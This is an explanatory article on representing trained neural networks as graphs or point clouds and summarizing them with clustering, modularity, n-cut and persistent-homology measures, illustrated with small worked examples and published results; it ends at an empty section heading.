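# Graph theory and topological data analysis for describing trained neural networks

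## How a trained network becomes a graph or a shape

Graph theory and topological data analysis are branches of mathematics that describe how the parts of an object are connected. To apply them to a trained neural network, researchers turn the network into a graph (dots with lines between them) or a cloud of points. They then summarize the graph or cloud with a few numbers that measure how well it splits into groups, how its parts join up as weaker connections are added, and how many loops it has. These numbers are fairly easy to compute for a small network, but it is much harder to work out whether they carry any information about what the network has learned or how it will behave.

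### Neurons, weights and training

A neural network is a mathematical function made of units called neurons, which are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. If x is the list of activations in one layer, the activations in the next are φ(Wx + b), where the matrix W holds the weights, b holds the constants and φ is the fixed function. Training starts with random values for W and b and changes them in many small steps to reduce the network's error on a set of examples.

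Even a toy network has too many weights to read. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, trained networks to tell two kinds of small greyscale image apart. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels and the networks have one middle layer of 64 neurons, so the first table of weights alone has 50,176 entries. Reading them one by one might not teach anyone much anyway. When the researchers scrambled the sizes of the weights but let every connection keep its sign, accuracy on an easy pair of classes barely moved. The exact size of a given weight mattered little there. (On a hard pair the sizes did matter: replacing every weight by +1 or −1 brought accuracy down to chance.)

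Inspecting a network neuron by neuron can also miss its separate parts. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks and scored how cleanly they could damage one task while sparing another. In networks with one common activation function, switching off groups of neurons scored 0.00, while switching off well-chosen mixtures of neurons scored 0.47.

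Some researchers want a summary of the whole network. Jankowski and colleagues criticize mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside a network, for concentrating on local circuits and overlooking patterns in the overall wiring.

### Six nodes and seven edges

A graph is a set of nodes and edges, each edge joining two nodes. The obvious way to turn a neural network into a graph is to make every neuron a node and every weight an edge. This is the weight graph. The number on each edge is its edge weight, usually the absolute value of the network's weight. Other choices of node and edge give quite different graphs.

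The standard measures are easiest to see on a small graph, such as one with six nodes, A to F. Edges join A, B and C into one triangle and D, E and F into another, and a bridge edge joins C to D. Each edge within a triangle has weight 0.9, and the bridge has weight 0.2.

A node's degree is the number of edges it has, so A has degree 2 and C has degree 3. In a weighted graph, one usually adds up the weights of those edges instead, which gives A a strength of 1.8 and C a strength of 2.0. The path length between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest route between them. A and F are three steps apart, and the average over all 15 pairs is 1.8. When edges have weights, a strong connection should count as a short one. Centeno, Moreni and colleagues (2022), in *A hands-on tutorial on network and topological neuroscience*, therefore turn each weight w into a distance, for instance 1/w, before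 finding the shortest routes. The bridge then has length 5 and a triangle edge has length of about 1.1.

The clustering coefficient of a node is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are connected by an edge. A has two neighbours, B and C, which are connected, so its coefficient is 1. C has three neighbours, which make three pairs, and only A and B are connected, so its coefficient is 1/3. The average over the graph is 0.78.

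A module, or community, is a set of nodes with strong connections inside it and weak connections to the rest. The two triangles are the modules here. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, give the usual score for finding modules by computer, modularity Q. Q is the share of edges inside groups minus the share expected if the edges were placed at random while every node kept its degree. The subtraction is needed because putting every node in one group would always give the largest share of edges inside groups. Ignoring weights, six of the seven edges lie inside a triangle (0.86) and random placement would put half of them there, so Q is 0.36. With all six nodes in one group, Q is 1 − 1 = 0.

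In a plain layered network, the clustering coefficient of the weight graph is zero whatever the network has learned. Edges run only from one layer to the next, so two neighbours of the same neuron never have an edge between them, and the graph has no triangles. Anyone who wants to study clustering has to build a different graph.

### Four points on a square

A graph records connections between pairs of nodes. A simplicial complex also records larger groups by filling in some of the graph's triangles, tetrahedra and higher-dimensional equivalents. Each filled piece must include all its faces, edges and corners. The Betti numbers count the holes in each dimension: β₀ is the number of separate components, β₁ the number of unfilled loops and β₂ the number of enclosed voids.

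*Manifold-Matching Autoencoders* (2026) has a worked example with four points at the corners of a square inscribed in a circle of radius 1. The square's sides have length √2, about 1.41, and its diagonals have length 2. A Vietoris–Rips complex, the most common construction for points, joins every two points that lie no further apart than a chosen threshold and fills in every group whose members are all joined to one another. When the threshold is below √2, the four points are isolated, so β₀ = 4 and β₁ = 0. At √2 the four sides appear together, connecting the points into one component around an empty middle, so β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 1. At 2 both diagonals appear and all four points are joined to one another, so the solid tetrahedron they span fills the loop and β₁ returns to 0.

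*The importance of the whole* (Sizemore, Phillips-Cremins and colleagues, 2019) explains the simple algebra behind this picture for brain researchers. β₁ is the number of independent closed circuits minus the number of those that filled triangles account for. A graph has (edges − nodes + components) independent circuits. At threshold 1.41 that makes 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, and there are no filled triangles, so β₁ = 1. At threshold 2 there are six edges, which makes 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 circuits, but the four filled triangles account for all three, so β₁ = 0.

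A sequence of complexes that only grows, like this one, is called a filtration. Persistent homology follows each component, loop or void through the filtration and records where it appears (its birth) and where it disappears (its death). The list of these pairs is the persistence diagram. For the square, the diagram in dimension 0 contains (0, √2) three times, because three components vanish in the merger, and (0, ∞) once, for the component that remains. In dimension 1 it contains only (√2, 2). People generally read a long gap between birth and death as a sign of a real feature and a short gap as noise, though Sizemore and colleagues warn that this is not always right.

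How long a loop lasts also depends on how one measures distance. *A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces* (2019) takes the four corners of a square with sides of length 1 and uses taxicab distance, which is measured along the sides. The diagonals then have length 2, and the loop lasts from 1 to 2. With straight-line distance, the same four points have a loop that lasts from 1 to 1.41, less than half as long.

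Adding a weighted graph's edges from strongest to weakest also gives a filtration. In the six-node graph, both triangles appear at 0.9, already filled, and the six components merge into two. Nothing changes until 0.2, when the bridge joins those two into one. The gap between 0.9 and 0.2 shows the same modular structure without anyone having to divide the nodes into modules.

In a neural network, the points might be neurons. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026) treats each neuron in a layer as a point whose coordinates are its incoming weights. For the image classifier above, this would give 64 points in a 784-dimensional space. Two neurons are close if their incoming weights are similar, whether or not a connection joins them. The paper states explicitly that a loop in this complex is therefore not a circuit that a signal could travel around, which is easy to forget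 when looking at a diagram.

Persistence diagrams are less sensitive to small changes in the input than graphs built with a fixed threshold. If an analyst had set the threshold for the square at 1.42 and one side then grew by a hundredth, its edge would drop out and the loop would be gone, but the diagram would hardly change. *A Survey of Topological Machine Learning Methods* (Hensel, Moor and Rieck, 2021) states the general result, the stability theorem: changing the input by some amount moves the diagram by no more than that amount. If every distance in the square shifted by up to 0.1, the loop would still appear between 1.31 and 1.51 and disappear between 1.9 and 2.1. This stability protects the result against small errors but does not make it meaningful.

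Tracking connected components takes little computation, but tracking loops and voids requires the computer to keep track of triangles and larger pieces, and 64 points already have 41,664 possible triangles. In *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) call computation probably the most critical drawback of the whole approach.

### What an invariant keeps and what it loses

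Swapping two neurons within a middle layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. A summary that changed under such a swap would depend on how the neurons happened to be numbered. Average path length, Betti numbers and persistence diagrams are invariants, meaning that they stay the same however one labels or draws the object.

Two different objects can share an invariant, however. Sizemore and colleagues illustrate this with four graphs. Two are large rings, one with three modules and one with none. The other two are not rings, but again one has three modules and the other has none. Topology groups the two rings together, while the usual graph statistics pair each ring with the non-ring that has the same degrees and number of modules.

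A topological summary can lose nearly all the information about a neural network. Ballester and colleagues show that the Betti numbers of the wiring, with the weights left out, depend only on the number of neurons and connections. A network with layers of 3, 4, 2 and 1 neurons has 10 neurons and 22 connections, so β₁ = 1 − 10 + 22 = 13. A network with layers of 2, 5, 2 and 1 has the same counts and therefore the same β₁, as does either network with its layers in reverse order. Because the weights are left out, each network has the same 13 loops before and after training. The survey also reports a proof by Chowdhury and colleagues that the ranks of path homology, a variant designed for graphs with directed edges, depend only on the layer widths and not on the order of the layers. Any summary of learning therefore has to use the weights or the activations.

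Graph summaries are also limited because they treat each neuron as a separate unit, even though they ignore the neurons' order. Saha and colleagues found the separate parts in their experiment only after mixing neurons together. A graph with one node per neuron may well show no modules in such a network.

### Two traditions

Network science, the first of the two traditions, studies systems as different as telephone networks and friendships. Much of its methodology for describing trained neural networks came through brain research. Amer and Maul credit the neuroscientists Olaf Sporns and Edward Bullmore, among others, with applying graph theory to the brain. In a typical brain-imaging study, the nodes are brain regions, and an edge connects two regions whose activity rises and falls together. One of the best-known findings is that brains are small-world networks, which have dense local clusters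 but short paths between any two nodes.

The best overview of topological data analysis for neural networks is the survey by Ballester and colleagues. They sort the work into four groups: the bare architecture, the input and output spaces, the weights and activations inside the network, and the course of training. They are cautious about the third group, which is the largest, because most of its experiments used older and simpler designs and so provide little evidence about transformers, the design behind current language models. They also call for more tests against plain statistics, because Girrbach and colleagues had found that simpler measures capture most of the information in neural persistence, an influential topological score for the weights.

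### From a graph to a tested claim

Graph theory and topological data analysis use much the same steps to describe a trained network. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) follow these steps in order in *Looking Inside LLMs*, using a method they openly borrow from brain imaging.

The user first chooses a graph, then summarizes it. Huang and colleagues made each attention head a node. An attention head is a component that lets a language model draw on earlier words in a text. They joined the pairs of heads whose activity was most alike across a set of questions, so their graph is a functional graph. They then computed its average clustering coefficient, C, and its global efficiency, E, which is the average of 1 divided by the path length and is high when paths are short.

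Neither number means much until it is compared with what chance would produce. Centeno and colleagues point out that thresholding even normally distributed data can produce some supposed signatures of complex organisation. Huang and colleagues therefore shuffled the edges, keeping every node's degree, and divided each measure by its value in the shuffled graphs. Their small-world index is (C / C_rand) × (E / E_rand). This baseline may still be too easy to beat. If one head resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the first will tend to resemble the third, so a graph of similarities tends to contain many triangles, which shuffling breaks up.

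Across different language models, and across successive training snapshots of one model, Pythia-6.9B, a higher index correlated with better predictions of the answers on a reasoning test. The evidence from the snapshots is weak because a model improves at most things during training, so any quantity that changes steadily over the same period will correlate with its performance.

The last step is to test whether the summary predicts anything. Huang and colleagues removed weights from six models, taking fewer from heads whose connections lay mostly within their own module. On one standard text collection, the resulting models had up to 20% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than models thinned by rival methods. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the graph guided a decision that could have made the models worse.

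## Choosing what counts as a node and a connection

Huang and colleagues built their graph from attention heads with similar activity. A graph built from the weights of the same language models would have had different nodes and edges, and probably different modules. Each construction preserves some facts about a network and drops others, so none suits every purpose. A result about modules or loops therefore holds only for the kind of graph used to find it.

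### One small layer, five constructions

Suppose that three neurons, A, B and C, feed two neurons in the next layer, P and Q, through these weights:

| | from A | from B | from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| to P | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| to Q | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

The weight graph has five nodes and six edges, and its strongest edge is A–P, at 0.9. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) joins all the layers of simple networks into one such graph, from the input pixels to the outputs. *Neural Persistence* (2018), which introduced the neural persistence score, also treats each pair of neighbouring layers as a separate graph.

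Now suppose A's activation is zero for every input, much like a corner pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit, which is nearly always black. The weight of 0.9 then always multiplies zero and has no effect on what the network does, but it is still the strongest edge in the weight graph.

The activation graph avoids this problem by multiplying each weight by the activation, for one particular input, of the neuron it leaves, and taking the absolute value. If A, B and C have activations 0, 1 and 2, both of A's edges get weight 0 and drop out of the graph. The strongest edge is now C–Q (0.6 × 2 = 1.2), followed by C–P (0.8), B–P (0.5) and B–Q (0.3). Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, call the activation graph the induced network and the weight graph the static network. Each input produces its own activation graph,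 so a test set of 10,000 images produces 10,000 graphs. *Topological Uncertainty* (2021) uses a separate graph for each layer as well as each input.

A functional graph connects nodes whose activity is similar, regardless of the weights. If B and C tend to rise and fall together, B–C is an edge, although no weight connects them. A is constant, so it gets no edges. Huang and colleagues measured each head's activity by the numbers it uses to search the earlier text, averaged over each answer. Two heads can have similar activity because one drives the other or because both respond to the same thing in the question, and the graph looks the same either way.

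An attribution graph estimates how much one component contributed to another, or to the output, on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) computes each edge as the source's activation times a weight. The activation graph uses the same product but discards its sign and direction. In the small layer, the edges into P would be 0, +0.5 and −0.8, which add up to the −0.3 that P receives before its bias (the constant that each neuron adds). The activation graph has edges of 0.5 and 0.8 there, without the signs that show the two contributions largely cancel.

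The last construction is the point cloud of incoming weights. P is (0.9, 0.5, −0.4) and Q is (0.2, −0.3, 0.6), so they are 1.46 apart. The distance depends on the signs of the weights, and would be only 0.75 with absolute values. It also depends on the useless input A, because the cloud, like the weight graph, contains no information about which inputs are ever active.

The weight graph and the point cloud also depend on the scale of the weights, which can change without affecting the network's outputs. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In such a network, one can double P's bias and all its incoming weights and halve all its outgoing weights. The edge A–P then goes from 0.9 to 1.8, but the outputs stay exactly the same. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* analyses one version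 of the cloud in which every point has length 1, which removes the effect of the doubling. However, P's outgoing weights are coordinates of the points in the next layer, and halving them moves those points even after rescaling. The paper warns against treating this normalization as a complete solution.

### Signs, biases and direction

Absolute values are the usual choice because most methods sort the edges by strength. *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (2017) explains the problem with sorting signed weights. A strong negative weight can matter to the output as much as a strong positive one, but sorting from highest to lowest puts it near the end. In the small layer, C–P, at −0.4, would come last, behind the much weaker A–Q. Taking absolute values corrects the order but hides cancellation between positive and negative weights.

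Pérez-Fernández, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Measuring the Similarity of Neural Networks with Persistent Homology*, reject plain absolute values because changing the sign of a weight changes the network. Instead, they make each negative weight positive and reverse its edge. C→P at −0.4 becomes P→C at 0.4, and B→Q at −0.3 becomes Q→B at 0.3. The graph of the small layer now contains a directed cycle, B→P→C→Q→B, although no signal travels around it in the network.

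In a plain layered network, the reversal does not change their persistence diagrams, so absolute values alone would have given the same result. A layered graph has no triangles for their complex to fill in. It has only nodes and edges, which form the same number of components and loops whichever way the edges point. The reversal could still matter for a measure that depends on edge direction, such as directed path length.

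A graph can easily miss the effect of biases. P's total of −0.3 becomes 0 under ReLU, so P is inactive. A bias of 0.5 would raise the total to 0.2 and activate P, but none of the six edges would change in either the weight graph or the activation graph. In the activation graph, the effect appears one layer later, because the edges leaving P are no longer zero. Filan and colleagues leave biases out of the graph, and *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* leaves them out of the cloud. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues say they could have ignored biases, but they give them their own nodes, which cannot be part of a loop if they have only one edge.

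Most weight graphs are undirected, which suits the standard algorithms for finding modules. But ignoring direction creates paths that do not exist in the network. If neurons A and B both feed into neuron P, they are two steps apart in the graph, although nothing passes from A to B through P. Average path length therefore includes paths that no signal can follow.

Edges can also enter a filtration in the wrong order. Persistent homology often works with distances, so the smallest numbers come first. But as *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) points out, a large number in an activation graph means a strong flow of information, not a long distance. The analyst must either start from the largest edge or convert the weights. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues convert each weight w to 1 − |w|/m, where m is the largest absolute weight in the network. If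 the small layer were the whole network, A–Q would become 0.78 and A–P would become 0. They replace that 0 with 0.000001 because they use 0 to mean no connection.

### Neurons, channels, heads or features

Convolutional networks, a common design for images, slide small grids of weights called filters across a picture. This produces a set of channels, each a grid of activations showing where some pattern occurs. Filan and colleagues treat each channel as one node. A slice of a filter, often 3 × 3 weights, connects two channels in neighbouring layers. The researchers add up the absolute values of these weights to get one number for the connection.

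That number doesn't depend on how the weights are arranged. A slice with the columns −1, 0 and 1 responds to vertical edges in the picture, and a slice with 2/3 in all nine places blurs it, but the absolute values in each add up to 6. Filan and colleagues also tried the square root of the sum of squares, which ignores the arrangement too, and found much the same results. Where the network uses batch normalization, which standardizes a channel's activity between layers, they rescale the weights to match. Otherwise, a connection could look strong because of a scale that batch normalization removes.

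Gebhart and colleagues keep the whole filter by giving every position in every channel its own node, so a 28 × 28 channel becomes 784 nodes instead of one. Most possible edges have zero weight because each filter covers only a small patch, but the graph is still far larger.

Language models offer a wider choice of nodes, including neurons and attention heads. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons but only 1,024 attention heads, so a graph of heads is much easier to handle. Researchers can still define the edges between heads in different ways. For example, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) derives them from a score for how each pair of heads interacts.

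Ameisen and colleagues use features as nodes instead of attention heads or neurons, because a head plays many unrelated roles and a single neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. Features are units that are rarely active and easier to interpret. They come from a second network trained to imitate the model's layers of neurons. The largest such network for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

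The nodes then belong to the imitation, not the model itself. When Ameisen and colleagues substituted the features for the neurons of a smaller, 18-layer model, the imitation predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. For each attribution graph, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly. They acknowledge that the imitation could still reach the same output by a different mechanism, so they check the graphs by changing features and observing the effects.

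### Why transformers fit the layered graph badly

In a plain network, each layer receives input only from the one before. A transformer has a residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Every layer reads from this list and adds its output to it, so what layer 2 adds is available to layer 20. A model with 32 layers has 31 pairs of neighbouring layers but 496 pairs in which the earlier layer can directly affect the later one.

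*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these indirect connections virtual weights. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, an early neuron adds (1, 0.5) to the stream when active, and a later neuron reads the stream with weights (0.4, −0.2). The virtual weight between the two neurons is 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.3.

A graph of all the virtual weights would include many accidental connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, which expand into about 331 million virtual weights. Thousands of components share a stream of 256 numbers, so unrelated components inevitably overlap. The largest virtual weight leading directly from the token "IN" to the output favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Removing the 70%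 of virtual weights with the least effect on the output barely worsened the model's predictions.

This is close to the 0.9 weight in the small layer, although "IN" does occur and only its continuation never does. Claude 3.5 Haiku provides an even closer match, since many of its virtual weights join features that were never active together across millions of tokens. The size of a virtual weight is therefore an unreliable guide to its importance, though large weights are not always misleading. In the tiny model, the strongest connections of a feature for Chinese text predicted Chinese characters, and they did help.

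Attention poses a different difficulty. For each prompt, an attention head computes how much each word draws on each earlier word, so a fixed graph of the weights can't contain these connections. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention pattern fixed for the prompt they are studying and trace the information that passes through it. Their graph therefore shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why it moved.

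Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the model has to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already supplied. The model answers "DAG", but the word "National" has hardly any influence on this answer in the attribution graph. They suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing where the attention heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

### Which edges to keep

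Similarity can be computed for every pair of components, so a functional graph starts with an edge between every two nodes. Weight graphs of fully connected layers are nearly as dense. Many measures need a sparser graph, which researchers commonly get by keeping either every edge above a fixed cut-off or only the strongest edges, up to a fixed share of the total (a fixed density).

In the small layer's weight graph, a cut-off of 0.45 and a density of 50% both keep A–P, C–Q and B–P. If all the weights double, the cut-off keeps five edges, while the density rule keeps the same three. A fixed density isn't affected by differences of scale, which is a good reason for Huang and colleagues to use it on models whose similarity scores may be higher or lower overall. But if one model's heads are strongly related and another's hardly at all, both graphs still have the same share of edges, and the weaker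 graph may consist mostly of noise.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, use fixed cut-offs more carefully. For each of ten million prompts, they found the five neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with the most estimated influence on the predicted next word. They connected neurons that appeared together in these lists unusually often. A plain count would favour neurons that appear often, since two unrelated neurons that each appear on 10% of prompts would coincide about 100,000 times by chance. Two that each appear on 1,000 prompts would coincide only 0.1 times on average, so even five coincidences would be far more than expected by chance.

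Shilov and colleagues connected two neurons only if they had at least five coincidences and a z-score of at least 8. The z-score measures how many standard deviations the number of coincidences lies above what the two neurons' separate frequencies would produce. With these cut-offs, a model whose neurons coincided only by chance would give an almost empty graph, whereas a density rule would still add connections until the graph reached the set density.

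Filan and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by keeping every nonzero edge with its weight, and a filtration does so by using every threshold in turn. Attribution graphs can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, which is too many to keep, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full graph explains.

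### The graph of an architecture

A network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how wide they are and which connections exist. Some of the best-known results about graphs and neural networks concern only the architecture's graph, which ordinary training does not change.

*Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (You, Leskovec and colleagues, 2020) represents an architecture as a relational graph. Each node stands for a group of neurons in every layer, and an edge between two nodes means that each group feeds the other from one layer to the next. An ordinary fully connected layer gives a complete graph, whose clustering coefficient and average path length are both 1. The researchers generated 3,942 graphs with 64 nodes, built a five-layer network from each and trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They adjusted layer widths so that all the networks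 needed about the same computation.

The complete graph had an error rate of 33.34%, and the best graph had 32.05%. Picking the best of nearly 4,000 graphs slightly exaggerates the improvement. But the good graphs lay in one region, with clustering between 0.10 and 0.50 and path lengths between 1.82 and 2.75, which would be unlikely to happen by chance.

These two measures cannot distinguish between two trained networks with fully connected layers, because both networks score 1 on each measure. Jiaxuan You and colleagues did make a preliminary attempt to extract a relational graph from trained weights. They grouped the neurons of a fully connected network into 64 nodes, combined the weights between each pair of groups into one number and kept the edges above various thresholds. Before training, the graphs looked random. After training, they had moved towards the good region but had not reached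 it.

The weak point is how neurons are grouped into nodes. When a network is built from a relational graph, that graph determines which neurons in different layers belong to the same node. But the numbering of neurons in a fully connected network is arbitrary, so renumbering one layer could change the extracted graph.

In *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance*, Arya and Lee (2026) applied the method to graphs of 128 nodes divided into as many as eight communities. They varied the share of each node's edges that led outside its own community. With five layers, no configuration did worse than the fully connected baseline, which had an error rate of 33.28%. But the error fell as more edges led outside, and the best graphs had a modularity near or below zero. Sparse graphs without communities also beat the baseline, so the sparse wiring may explain more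 of the improvement than the communities do.

With eight layers, every community configuration Arya and Lee tested did worse than the baseline. They suggest that repeated exchanges between nodes make the nodes' activations too similar. But they compare both depths with the same five-layer baseline, so some of the decline may come from the extra layers alone.

Stier's doctoral thesis, *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), also builds networks from graphs and studies how their structure affects accuracy, robustness and energy use. All this work helps someone decide which connections to build, but it does not show whether a fully connected network has learned modules of its own.

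| Question | Construction | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons have strong learned connections? | Weight graph | Whether those connections are ever used |
| Which connections are in use for this input? | Activation graph | Cancellation between positive and negative contributions |
| Which components behave alike across inputs? | Functional graph | Whether one influences the other |
| What contributed to this output? | Attribution graph | Why attention moved the information |
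| Which neurons have similar incoming weights? | Point cloud | How active the inputs are |
| Which connections should a new network have? | Architecture graph | Everything learned in training |

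## Finding modules in the weights

The weight graph shows which neurons have strong learned connections, but it doesn't mark the boundaries between modules. To find modules, a researcher needs a score for any proposed division of the neurons and a way to search for a division that scores well.

### The normalized cut

Filan and colleagues score a division by its normalized cut, or n-cut. In a weight graph, a neuron's degree is the sum of the weights on its edges. The volume of a group X, vol(X), is the sum of its neurons' degrees, and W(X, rest) is the total weight of the edges between the group and the rest of the network. For k groups,

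n-cut = W(X₁, rest) / vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest) / vol(Xₖ).

Each term is the share of one group's connection weight that leaves the group, so a low n-cut means clear modules.

Suppose that inputs E and F feed outputs G and H. The edges E–G and F–H have weight 0.9, and the edges E–H and F–G have weight 0.1. Every neuron has degree 1. The natural split puts E with G and F with H. Each group has a volume of 2, and the edges between the groups have a total weight of 0.2, so the n-cut is 0.2/2 + 0.2/2 = 0.2. If all four weights were 0.5, the edges between the groups would have a total weight of 1.0 and the n-cut would be 1.0. No other split into two groups would have a lower n-cut.

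Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that nobody has a fast method that always works on large graphs. Filan and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering:

1. Write the edge weights in a square table A, the adjacency matrix, with a row and a column for each neuron.
2. Put the degrees on the diagonal of a second matrix, D. In the small layer they are all 1.
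3. Compute the normalized Laplacian, L = D⁻¹(D − A). Here it has 1s on the diagonal and minus the edge weights elsewhere.
4. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per neuron, that L merely multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. For k = 2, in the order E, F, G, H, they are (1, 1, 1, 1) with eigenvalue 0 and (1, −1, 1, −1) with eigenvalue 0.2.
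5. Use each neuron's entries in these eigenvectors as its coordinates. E and G land on (1, 1), and F and H land on (1, −1).
6. Group the points with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats until the groups settle.

The method recovers the natural split. With uniform weights, the second-smallest eigenvalue rises to 1 and several eigenvectors share it, so they don't determine a unique split.

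### Modularity Q and its faults

The older score, modularity Q, compares the weight inside groups with what chance would put there. Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021), in *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, give the weighted formula:

Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − dᵢdⱼ/2m),

where the sum runs over pairs of nodes in the same group, dᵢ is the degree of node i and m is the total edge weight. In the small layer, the natural split has 90% of the weight inside groups where chance would put 50%, so Q is 0.4. With uniform weights Q is 0.

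The chance term treats any two nodes as possible neighbours, but neurons in the same layer never connect. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) therefore computes Q on a modified graph. It keeps only connections above a threshold, then gives each pair of neurons an edge whose weight is the number of neurons connected to both. Two inputs that feed the same three neurons get an edge of weight 3, although the network has no direct connection between them.

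Watanabe and colleagues merged data from three unrelated small networks and trained one network on all of it. Their method, which groups neurons with similar connections, recovered the three parts. They also trained 300 networks on data of this kind and compared Q with the error on new data. In most settings, networks with a higher Q had a lower error, with a correlation as strong as −0.61, but the correlation was 0.04 in one setting and −0.03 on real statistics about Japanese municipalities. Q seems to have tracked performance where the task consisted of clearly separate parts, which is true of few tasks.

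Q can also be high in a graph that has no modules. For example, if 100 nodes are joined in a ring in random order, cutting the ring into ten arcs of ten nodes leaves 90% of the edges inside arcs. Chance would put 10% there, so Q is 0.8. The formula corrects for chance as if the division had been chosen in advance, but the search picks the best of an enormous number of divisions. The problem is worst in sparse graphs, such as pruned neural networks.

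The division with the highest Q can also merge small modules. Take a ring of triangles with one edge joining each triangle to the next. With six triangles, Q is 0.58 if each triangle is a module and 0.54 if they are merged in pairs. With 30 triangles, the scores are 0.72 and 0.81. The triangles are just as distinct in the larger ring, but the weight expected by chance inside each one is so small that merging them barely increases the amount Q subtracts.

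The analyst fixes the number of groups when using n-cut, so the score isn't used to decide whether to merge two of them. But a search can find a low n-cut by chance, so the value needs to be compared with a baseline.

### Trained networks against their own shuffles

Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with 50 copies in which they had randomly shuffled the weights within each layer. They call a network absolutely clusterable if its n-cut is low, and relatively clusterable if its n-cut is low compared with those of the shuffled copies.

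They started with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks, with four middle layers of 256 neurons. The networks learned to classify MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Some trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. Others trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1) or on their squares (L2). After training, the researchers pruned each network, removing weights until 90% were gone. They used 12 clusters and trained five networks per condition. On MNIST, the average n-cuts were:

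| Training | Pruned | Trained network | Its shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | No | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | No | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | No | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Plain | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | Yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | Yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | Yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

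Before training, the n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4. Pruning lowered the n-cut of the plain networks by 1.14 and that of their shuffles by 0.98, so most of the drop came from having fewer weights. Dropout made a clearer difference, and the pruned dropout networks had n-cuts furthest below those of their shuffles. Dropout might be expected to blur modules instead, because a neuron that can't rely on any one input should spread its weights widely.

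Even these networks were hardly divided into separate parts. An n-cut of 8.35 over 12 clusters means that, on average, 70% of a cluster's connection weight leads out of it, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies.

The L1 networks' failure seems to be due as much to the measure as to the networks. An L1 penalty pushes most weights towards zero, and scattering the few large ones at random probably leaves some small groups of neurons almost cut off, which improves the n-cut by lowering it. In some L2 networks, small groups had likewise effectively disconnected from the rest, and the n-cut was near zero. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero, because they thought the low values misrepresented the bulk of the network. That view is reasonable, but they discarded runs based on the quantity they were measuring, so the L2 rows deserve less trust than the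 others.

The results for pruned MLPs held up with 4, 7 or 10 clusters. With two clusters, none of 40 networks beat all its shuffles.

Convolutional networks gave much weaker results. None of the 40 small pruned networks with three convolutional layers had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. Without pruning, only the networks trained with an L2 penalty reliably passed this test, with an n-cut of 8.05 on MNIST against 10.25 for the shuffles. The researchers also trained deeper VGG networks on CIFAR-10. Only one of the 25 passed without pruning. After pruning, nine of the ten trained with dropout (with or without L2) passed, while all 15 trained without dropout failed.

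Six published models trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, did better. Five had a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffles, and the sixth, Inception-V3, had a lower n-cut than 99 of its own. The margins were often tiny. ResNet-50's n-cut was 4.125, only 1.4% below its shuffles' average of 4.185, but the shuffles vary so little that this gap is very unlikely to be chance. The low absolute values come mainly from the architecture, since a run of neighbouring layers in a deep network makes a fairly good cluster whatever its weights are.

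### Where the clusters come from

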